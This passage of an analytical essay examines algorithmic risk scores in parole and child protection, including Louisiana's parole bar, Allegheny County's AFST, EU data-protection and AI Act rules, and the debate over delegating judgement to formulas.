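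Kyles could point to votes he had won, but Joseph never gets a vote, so the state could say that nobody knows whether the board would have released him. The state's records could settle much of this. If the board used to parole, say, 20% of moderate-risk applicants, their chance has now fallen to zero, and a court could see that the group will serve longer without having to guess what would have happened to one man.

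No court appears to have ruled on Louisiana's bar. A victory would probably give Joseph only a hearing under the older rules, and he would still have to persuade the board that the revocation was not his.

### When a score counts as the decision in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, including for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An agency might expect to avoid the rule by having an employee confirm every score.

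In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company that supplies scores to argue that only the recipient makes a decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA said that it only supplied a number and that the lender had decided. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

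Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends on what staff do in practice. If a European agency used a tool like the AFST, a court would want to know how often staff departed from its default. Allegheny's staff followed the first version's rule for 61% of flagged referrals, which looks like real human decision-making, whereas a rate of 98% would not. Article 22 would probably not apply to a case like Colorado's, where teams investigated high scorers no more often when they could see the score.

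Trade secrecy is also a weaker defence in Europe than in Wisconsin. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

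The GDPR does not cover prisons and other authorities when they carry out criminal penalties. Directive 2016/680 does, and its Article 11 forbids solely automated decisions that seriously affect someone unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. Louisiana's bar would be hard to reconcile with this rule, since it removes the people who could intervene. The Court of Justice has not said whether its SCHUFA reasoning applies to the directive, though its wording is close to the GDPR's.

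The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds rules for the systems themselves. Since February 2025 it has banned predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Its high-risk list includes other tools that assess the risk of reoffending for police or prison authorities, and probably covers Catalonia's RisCanvi. Makers of these tools will have to document and test them and provide for human oversight, and people affected by a decision will have a right to an explanation of the system's role in it. The public will see little of this because it has no access to the register of law enforcement systems.

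These duties were to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July moved the date for listed uses such as this one to 2 December 2027. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, and RisCanvi dates from 2009. RisCanvi may not be covered at all, because the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 suggest that some systems using logistic regression are too simple to count as AI. It would be odd for a prisoner's rights to depend on how complicated the formula is, and the guidelines do not bind courts.

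The high-risk list does not name child protection. The nearest entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. A tool like Hello Baby, which decides who is offered help, might fall under it. A score used to decide whether to investigate a family probably falls outside it, because it does not determine eligibility. Two other entries, on tools that help a judge apply the law to the facts and tools that police use to estimate someone's risk of becoming a crime victim, could cover particular uses. On the most natural reading, the Act regulates Joseph's score but not the mother's, so she would have to rely on the GDPR.

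### Who answers for the score

Several people contributed to Joseph's predicament, and each can truthfully say that someone else made the decision that hurt him.

| | What it decided | Whom it can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Only prisoners rated low-risk can get parole | The department, which approves the tool |
| Corrections department | Which tool to use and where low risk ends | The legislature, which attached the penalty |
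| Developers | The factors and their weights | The legislature, which gave the score a use they had not planned |
| Parole board | Nothing, in the cases barred from it | The law, which keeps the case from it |

The senator who wrote the law did not answer reporters' questions about its effects, and the department did not answer questions about its use of the tool. Board policy barred the seven members from commenting on TIGER, and the chair said in a statement that the governor's reforms would "enhance public safety". Keith Jones, a former member, questioned the point of having a parole board.

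Child protection agencies and the developers of their algorithms have referred questions to each other. Brandon Nichols, who directs child protection in Los Angeles County, told Ho and Burke that how the algorithm worked was "beyond our expertise and experience" and referred detailed questions to the developers. A spokeswoman for Larimer County, Colorado, said her county did not have the variables and weights because they were part of the developers' code. When reporters asked Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein how the AFST worked, they deferred to Allegheny County, according to the Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). The county stressed that hotline workers make the decision and can always override the tool.

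The developers reply that their work is transparent, since they publish the fields and methods for each model that an agency puts fully into use. A statistician can use this information to learn how the model works, but it doesn't explain why a choice is acceptable in one place and not in another. Because of local worries about racial bias, the developers left criminal history and ZIP codes out of the Los Angeles tool, but they kept such data in the Pittsburgh-area tool. Both choices may be defensible, but an official in each county should be able to defend the local one without having to ask the developers in New Zealand.

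The hotline worker's part in the decision is the most visible, but she has the least control over the tool because she did not choose the outcome it predicts, its data or its cutoff. If she overrides a high score and the child dies, her name is on the file, whereas the family never finds out if she follows a wrong score. An agency that calls her the safeguard therefore owes her some protection when she reasonably disagrees with the score and the case turns out badly.

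American law also makes it hard to get compensation. Legislators are immune from suits over the laws they vote for, and parole board members are generally immune from suits over their decisions. The main federal civil rights statute does not allow suits for damages against state agencies, but it does allow them against a county whose own policy caused the violation. The mother therefore has a possible defendant, while Joseph mostly does not. But she would first have to show that an investigation based on a false record violated a constitutional right, and she would need the score to prove that the record mattered.

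The agency that uses a score is usually the best one to hold responsible. It chooses the tool, keeps the records, sees the outcomes and can stop using the tool, and no developer or screener can do all of these things. Louisiana is the exception, because the legislature tied the rating to an automatic bar on parole that the department cannot waive. The legislators are responsible for the bar, and the department for whether the rating is accurate.

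### What public inventories reveal

One way to hold agencies responsible is to make them list their tools. A 2023 law requires California to publish a yearly inventory of "high-risk" systems, meaning those that assist or replace human decisions that seriously affect people's lives. For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies responded, including the corrections department and the parole board, and none reported a high-risk system.

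The next year's inventory lists six in use. Three belong to the corrections department: COMPAS, the California Static Risk Assessment and the software that recommends responses to parole violations. All three were already known, and the department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The main change was that the technology department interviewed agencies about their answers this time.

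Agencies still classify their own systems. Six of them reported a high-risk system and later withdrew the report with the technology department's agreement. Most of these withdrawals look reasonable, such as that of a tool for studying traffic. The gaps in the law matter more. It covers only state agencies, which excludes the tool Los Angeles County uses on families, and only computational systems, which is presumably why the inventory omits the psychologists' risk ratings at parole hearings. Those are probably the most consequential risk ratings in California's parole system, because grant rates differ so much between prisoners rated low and high.

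The entries also contain less information about accuracy than they seem to. To check the accuracy of the California Static Risk Assessment, the department and a university run the algorithm separately to make sure the output is right. This would catch a programming fault, but it would not show whether people rated 5 commit violent crimes as often as the tool predicts, or whether its errors affect one group more than others. The entry lists a completed "revalidation" but gives no results.

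New York City's yearly disclosures have similar gaps. According to Defector, the city's child protection agency argues that public oversight of its algorithms is unnecessary because they only rank cases for staff to review. The same argument could be made about the AFST, and about SCHUFA's scores before the Court of Justice looked at how lenders used them. When staff cannot review every case, which families they look at depends on the ranking.

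Allegheny County was more open. It held public meetings before adopting the AFST and spent about $405,000 of the first version's $1.19 million cost on two outside evaluations, which it published. It also provided data that made the ACLU's critical audit possible. But this information is about the tool in general, so the Hackneys could read hundreds of pages about the AFST and still not learn what it had predicted about them.

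Disclosure also needs to be backed by a rule on how automated systems may be used. A California bill, SB 1248, would have forbidden state employees to use an automated system as the sole basis for a decision. It might have applied to the policy that excludes everyone with a score of 5 from the reentry programmes. The bill failed in the legislature's budget review in May 2026, according to CalMatters.

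### The Justice Department and the AFST

The US Justice Department's interest in the AFST was important because a government investigator can demand records that a parent cannot. In autumn 2022 several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool, including one on behalf of the Hackneys. Federal lawyers had encouraged some of the complaints, according to the Associated Press' sources. By March 2023 the department was investigating whether the county's use of the AFST discriminated against disabled people or other protected groups, and it planned to interview the Hackneys.

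The legal dispute is over whether the tool can lawfully use data about parents' disabilities. Traci LaLiberte, who studies disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, objects that the tool scores parents on characteristics they cannot change rather than on their behaviour. The county answers that the disability data help predict removal and that disabled parents may need more support. Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act let public bodies impose safety requirements based on "actual risks" but not on generalisations about disabled people. A statistical weight has features of both, because it comes from real cases but applies to every parent with the same record, including those who are coping well.

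The Justice Department found that Arizona's child protection agency had discriminated against disabled parents. In one case, the agency delayed returning a child to a mother with autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder because of general doubts about such mothers rather than anything she had done. If caseworkers may not judge parents this way, it is hard to see why an agency should be allowed to use a model to do so. But the county could reply that the AFST only helps decide who gets a visit, while Arizona kept a mother and child apart.

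The department has announced no result for Allegheny County. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a campaigning newsletter, described the inquiry in July as still open and without public findings. This is weak evidence that the inquiry is still active, since an agency can let one lapse without saying so. The county's current web page describes the AFST as in use and does not mention the investigation.

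## Whether such judgements should be delegated

Even if a score were accurate and had a good appeals procedure, an agency would still have to decide how far to let it determine where a child lives or when a prisoner goes free. Delegation ranges from a score that a Colorado screening team could ignore to Louisiana's automatic bar on parole. An argument that justifies showing staff a score may not justify using it to bar parole automatically.

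### The case for delegating

The main evidence for delegation comes from work begun by Paul Meehl, the psychologist who gave the broken-leg example. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes two ways of combining facts about a person. The clinical method is informal judgement, including discussion in case conferences. The mechanical method is a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Hotline screening teams and parole panels both use the clinical method.

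Researchers have compared the two many times since Burgess tested his parole score against two psychiatrists. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average. Recht gives the counts from this review and a later one:

| Review | Predictions compared | Formula better | About equal | People better |
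|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 136 | 46% | 48% | Under 6% |
| 2006 | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

The reviews cover many kinds of prediction, so they do not show that a particular hotline or parole tool predicts better than the staff who use it. But they make it hard to assume that experienced staff must be better.

Human judgement also varies with who is deciding and when. Suppose a parole board decides the same 100 files twice, months apart, and reaches different answers on 20 of them. If each file has one right answer, the board was wrong once on each of those 20 files, so at least 20 of its 200 decisions were wrong. A formula gives the same file the same result every time. That result may be wrong, but an agency can run the formula on 10,000 old cases, find the fault and change a weight. It is hard to test and correct a commissioner's judgement in this way.

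Refusing to use a better forecast also harms people. Suppose an agency can visit 100 of 1,000 reported families, and 60 of the 1,000 have a child in serious danger. If staff choosing whom to visit would find 24 of those 60 families and a formula would find 30, relying on the staff leaves six more endangered families without a visit and sends investigators to six more safe ones. Nobody can identify these families, so the agency will probably never hear a complaint.

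If a formula predicts at least as well as people who have the same facts, letting them override it will usually make the forecasts worse. Meehl's evidence therefore supports following the formula, rather than treating its score as advice, unless somebody knows an important fact that it leaves out.

### What Meehl's result assumes

Recht argues that statistical rules outperform human forecasters almost by definition once everyone accepts the terms of the comparison. The question must have only a few possible answers, such as whether a man reoffends. The facts must be in a form that a machine can read, and the human forecaster must have the same facts. The future must resemble the past, and performance must be judged only by the average over many cases. He calls the result "metrical determinism", because the choice of measure determines which method is best.

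One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If a share q of the people with the same recorded facts have the event, and everyone in the group gets the forecast p, the average Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when p equals q, so the best single forecast is the group's own rate. In the following example, 30% of prisoners with identical records reoffend.

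| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 30% for everyone | 0.21 |
| Psychologist whose hunches are unrelated to the outcome | 10% for half, 50% for the rest | 0.25 |
| Psychologist who detects a real difference | 10% for half, 50% for the rest, both correct | 0.17 |

A psychologist can beat the formula if she notices something that matters and is not in the record. Meehl accepted this but wanted someone to record her hunches and count how often they came true. If most were wrong, he thought, we should ignore them however sure she feels.

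Recht's derivation describes the best forecast anyone could make in hindsight. Real formulas are built from old and incomplete records, and Recht warns that they quickly lose accuracy as the population changes. The derivation also assumes that the person and the formula have the same facts, which is not true of hotline screening, since staff know what the caller said and some tools do not use it. That extra information may help explain why the Colorado teams with a score did at least as well as the score alone in Grimon and Mills's simulation.

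The most important condition for delegating a judgement is that somebody has already reduced the question to an outcome that can be counted, such as how many children enter foster care within two years. Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open questions such as "What does this family need?", which have no countable right answer. No later event can show whether a prisoner has served long enough for his crime. Meehl's evidence supports delegating the forecast, but a decision to grant parole or remove a child also involves questions that his evidence does not cover.

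Meehl hoped that formulas would free some of clinicians' time, not abolish their role. Recht adds that heavy use of formulas can erode the skills of the people who defer to them. An agency that relies on its staff to catch faulty scores would then gradually and unintentionally lose that safeguard.

### Being judged by other people's conduct

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected that a group's reoffending rate is not any one member's chance of reoffending. Ten years later the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered a similar objection in medicine by saying that if every patient were truly unique, doctors could not learn from their earlier patients either.

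Hill's reply deals with what we can know, but a moral complaint remains. Daniel, the invented robber, could accept the reoffending rate for men with his record and still object to spending another year in prison because of what those men did. His complaint is stronger when the inputs are not his own doing. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Hardt and Kim showing that models in many fields are hardly more accurate than models that use only people's circumstances. Daniel's sheet is easier to defend on this point because it consists mainly of his own convictions.

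Without a score, a parole board would still judge Daniel by comparing him with earlier prisoners, but it would rely on memory and have fewer cases to draw on. He cannot reasonably demand a forecast that ignores everyone else, but he can demand a chance to show how he differs from them. A hearing gives him that chance, which he would lose if a high score automatically barred his release. The complaint about being judged by other people's records also matters less when the consequences are mild, as when a high score leads to an offer of help.

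### Desert, remorse and the capacity to change

A man who killed someone and a man who sold drugs may both have a 10% risk of reoffending, but many people think they deserve different punishments. Defenders of risk scores can answer that the court already considered what each man deserves when it set his sentence, and that the forecast only affects how much of that sentence he spends in prison. This answer works fairly well for fixed terms, because the sentence limits what a score can do. Louisiana cannot hold Calvin Alexander beyond his 20 years, however high his score. The answer works badly for life sentences, where the limit is death and the forecast can determine most of the punishment.

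Keeping someone in prison for crimes he might commit also treats him as a hazard rather than as a person who can decide to obey the law. Using inputs that can change, such as completed treatment, partly answers this objection, but remorse is harder to record as data.

Leaving remorse out of a forecast makes it less accurate only if parole boards can recognise remorse. In *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 men who had been through California's parole process. Some said that commissioners could take a Hispanic man's fluency and education as manipulation, but could also conclude that he had not changed if he fitted their stereotype of a criminal. One man's advisers had warned him that his education might count against him.

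These are the men's own accounts, and nobody checked them against hearing transcripts. A board could record each commissioner's rating of a prisoner's remorse and compare it with what released prisoners later did, to see whether the ratings help predict crime. The comparison would not settle whether a remorseful man deserves release more than an equally safe man who feels no remorse, which is a question for the law.

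### Whether the response will help

Some economists defend prediction with the example of an umbrella. Carrying one does not change the chance of rain, so a forecast is enough to decide whether to take one. They argue that many policy decisions are similar. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not found a real case in which a forecast was enough to choose the best response.

Suppose one child has a 50% chance of serious harm, which family support would reduce to 45%. Another has a 20% chance, which the same support would reduce to 5%. If an agency can support only one child and ranks them by risk, it will help the first, but helping the second would prevent three times as much harm. Past records show fairly directly which children came to harm, but much less clearly which children would have been protected by support.

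Parole is closer to the decision to carry an umbrella, for which a forecast is enough, because a man in prison cannot burgle houses. But imprisonment may change what he does afterwards, as the Georgia research suggests. Wang and colleagues also point out that imprisonment is easier to frame as a prediction problem than rehabilitation is. An agency that starts with a risk score may therefore never ask which treatment would have made release safe.

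The best reply to this objection is that unaided officials do not know which children or prisoners would benefit either. Researchers can also test how decisions made with a tool affect people, instead of testing only its forecasts. The Colorado trial counted hospital visits after the teams had made their decisions, so a tool that found high-risk families but led only to useless investigations should have shown no benefit. An agency cannot justify a tool by its AUC alone, but it can answer the objection with evidence about what happened to people.

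### Reasons and blame

A formula cannot explain itself to a prisoner or feel responsible for a mistake. Supporters can reply that people often explain themselves badly, and that a simple formula gives unusually exact reasons. If Daniel had been on probation during the robbery, his sheet would show that he lost a point for it. But that would explain only why he scored 5 and not 6, and somebody would still have to tell him why a score of 5 should mean a longer time in prison.

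*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes a test for the people who supply such tools. They must give a justification that convinces the people they advise, and they must seek as many different counterarguments as possible. According to the paper, COMPAS fails this test because relevant criticisms of it have been dismissed. The test rightly places the duty to give reasons on people. For parole it would need to go further, since a justification could convince every member of the board before any prisoner had heard it.

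A legislature can make one agency answerable for an algorithm, as it can for a dangerous building, so delegating a judgement need not leave a gap in accountability. It did in Louisiana because everyone involved could blame somebody else.

### Political choices in technical form

The ACLU's auditors complained that the AFST's developers had settled questions of policy as if they were technical details. Officials without a tool settle the same questions and usually leave less evidence of how. If a county publishes a cutoff of 20%, residents can see how it weighs missing a child in danger against making a needless visit. They can then campaign to change the cutoff, which they cannot do with a screener's hunch. This argument holds only if the agency publishes the cutoff and the inputs in a form that residents can understand.

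Simple categories may serve public debate better than either. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American officials gave priority to groups such as health workers and the elderly, instead of ranking each person by predicted risk of death. Wang and colleagues argue that this let people see when their turn would come and debate the reasons, which included gratitude to health workers as well as risk. California's rule that a prisoner of 50 can qualify for a parole hearing after 20 years also relies on simple categories. But such rules are crude, and well-organised groups can lobby to be added.

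### *Against Predictive Optimization*

Wang and colleagues bring many of these objections together. They use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict a future event in someone's life and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and the AFST. They found at least partial evidence for each of their seven objections in all eight cases.

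An invented state called West Dakota illustrates several of the objections. It replaces its minimum driving age with a risk score, and accidents fall at first. Then families move to neighbourhoods that improve their children's scores, while teenagers who pass decide they must be safe drivers and take more risks.

Many of the seven objections also apply to officials who work without a tool:

| Objection to the tool | Officials without a tool |
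|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Same problem, though they can consider more responses |
| The recorded event is not the harm that matters | They can think about the harm itself, but learn partly from the same records |
| The data come from different people or conditions | Their experience does too |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | They usually predict no better |
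| Error rates differ between groups | Theirs can differ too |
| People cannot effectively challenge the result | They can answer questions, but may give no reasons |
| People learn to game the measure | Prisoners learn to impress commissioners |

The arithmetic behind the COMPAS dispute depends only on counts of right and wrong labels, so it applies equally to a parole board that sorts prisoners into "safe" and "dangerous" by instinct. Prisoners also try to game human boards. Some of the men Savage and colleagues surveyed had questioned other prisoners after their hearings and compiled profiles of the commissioners that included their "pet peeves".

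Two differences between human and algorithmic judgement remain. The first is that a faulty weight affects every family in the county, while a harsh screener affects only the families whose calls she takes. Wang and colleagues give the example of a pretrial tool built from 1.5 million cases in 300 places. In some of the places that now use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its cutoffs lead courts to detain too many people. The second difference is the cost of giving people a proper way to challenge decisions. Wang and colleagues argue that explaining a complicated model to everyone it affects, and hearing their appeals, would use up much of the money that automation saves. A short points sheet largely avoids this problem, and they accept that simple formulas can be about as accurate as complicated ones.

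Some of their evidence on the AFST is out of date. The county had already dropped the model of repeat reports that they describe, and the racial comparison they rely on predates the study by Rittenhouse and colleagues.

In their February 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues called these systems "presumptively illegitimate". They dropped that phrase from the abstract of the 2024 version, where they wrote instead that the systems fail on their own terms. They still demanded that developers show that a tool is not harmful, rather than leaving critics to prove that it is.

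This is a reasonable demand of a state that wants to investigate families or keep people in prison. But a hotline has to sort its calls somehow, so the fair test is whether the tool does less harm than the method it replaces. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, since they say a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative causes other serious harms. There is some evidence of this kind for the Colorado tool, but Louisiana has published none for its bar.

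### What prisoners and families ask for

Savage and colleagues sent ten open questions by post to men who had spent a median of 17 years in prison. One of the researchers had himself been in prison for more than 25 years. The men mostly wanted help preparing for a hearing rather than better forecasts. They suggested practice hearings with other prisoners, software to store their certificates, lists of employers who hire people with convictions, and explanations in Spanish for their families. One man said everything he had known about the process came from other prisoners.

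Savage and colleagues conclude that the men were not asking for systems that automate decisions, though two came close. One imagined an AI program that would sort his record by the board's own criteria and show when he had met them. Another said that commissioners who went against such an assessment would have to "clearly articulate why", which would resemble Hawaii's default in favour of low-risk prisoners. People who distrust a board's discretion may welcome a rule that limits it, provided that the rule counts what they have done in prison.

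The survey covers only released men, most of them Hispanic. Reentry organisations helped recruit them, so they may have had more support than most prisoners. Victims of crime, who also have a stake in parole, might ask for different tools. Savage and colleagues also warn that one of the men's own ideas, software that teaches applicants to speak the board's language, may lead commissioners to expect that language from everyone.

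In child protection, Moon and colleagues report that reviews and community design workshops have repeatedly criticised risk models for concentrating on a family's problems and neglecting its strengths. Glaberson's *The Epistemic Injustice of Algorithmic Family Policing* (2024) takes its title from a philosophical term for wronging people as sources of knowledge. The term fits the AFST in one respect, since the tool produces a score before anyone has asked the mother about her home. But screeners without a score do not ask her either, and she is first heard when an investigator visits.

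Much less is known about what children think. Olesk, Oguine and colleagues (2026) say in *A System of Care, Not Control* that ethical and practical barriers largely exclude young people in care from research on designing technology for them. They worked instead with ten guardians ad litem, volunteers whom courts appoint to speak for a child's interests. The guardians discussed online safety, not risk scores, and wanted tools that would build trust as well as allow some oversight. Adults cannot fully speak for children here, because a frightened child may want a visit that her parents resent.

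### Other uses for the same records

Agencies can use the same records and models without ranking people for investigation or refusing them release. The table shows which of the moral objections do not apply to these uses.

| Objection | Auditing past decisions | Finding people overlooked for release | Directing help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by others' conduct | Escapes | Mostly escapes | Mostly escapes |
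| Ignores desert and remorse | Mostly escapes | Escapes if a board still decides | Escapes |
| The response may not help | Escapes | Mostly escapes | Remains |
| No reasons or blame | Mostly escapes | Escapes if a board still decides | Partly remains |
| Hidden political choices | Remains | Remains | Remains |

A parole board could audit its decisions by listing the people it refused despite a low estimated risk, then checking whether one commissioner or one racial group accounts for too many of them. Laqueur and Copus's study of New York was an audit of this kind. Averages are the right measure here because the audit examines the board, and no prisoner's release depends on the result. Faults in arrest records still affect the audit, and it cannot show how refused prisoners would have behaved. Managers could also misuse it by pressing commissioners to match the risk score.

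A board could go further and use the list to find people who deserve another hearing. Suppose California's board offered an early new hearing to the 200 people with the lowest estimated risk among those it turned down in 2025. If a score was mistakenly low, the board would waste a hearing, but commissioners would still decide whether to release the person. Nobody would be worse off for having a high score, as long as the extra hearings did not take time from other prisoners. But men from heavily policed neighbourhoods would have longer records, so they would probably appear on the list less often than equally safe men from elsewhere.

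Directing help seems the least harmful use of these algorithms, though that depends on who offers the help. Allegheny County commissioned ethics reviews of its second algorithm, used for Hello Baby. According to NCCPR (2022), which campaigns against such tools, the reviews were generally favourable but suggested that a key part of the programme was unethical. A mother may not feel free to refuse help from a county that can also investigate her. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that parents who feel watched withdraw from people who could support them. The county could reduce this fear by keeping the programme's records away from the hotline and making the help easy to decline.

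Agencies can offer some kinds of help without scoring anyone. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminding defendants of their court dates reduced the number who failed to appear. A parole office could send similar reminders to everyone it supervises. A child protection agency could pay to repair the heating in any home where a caller reports that it has broken, without first estimating which children the agency will later remove.
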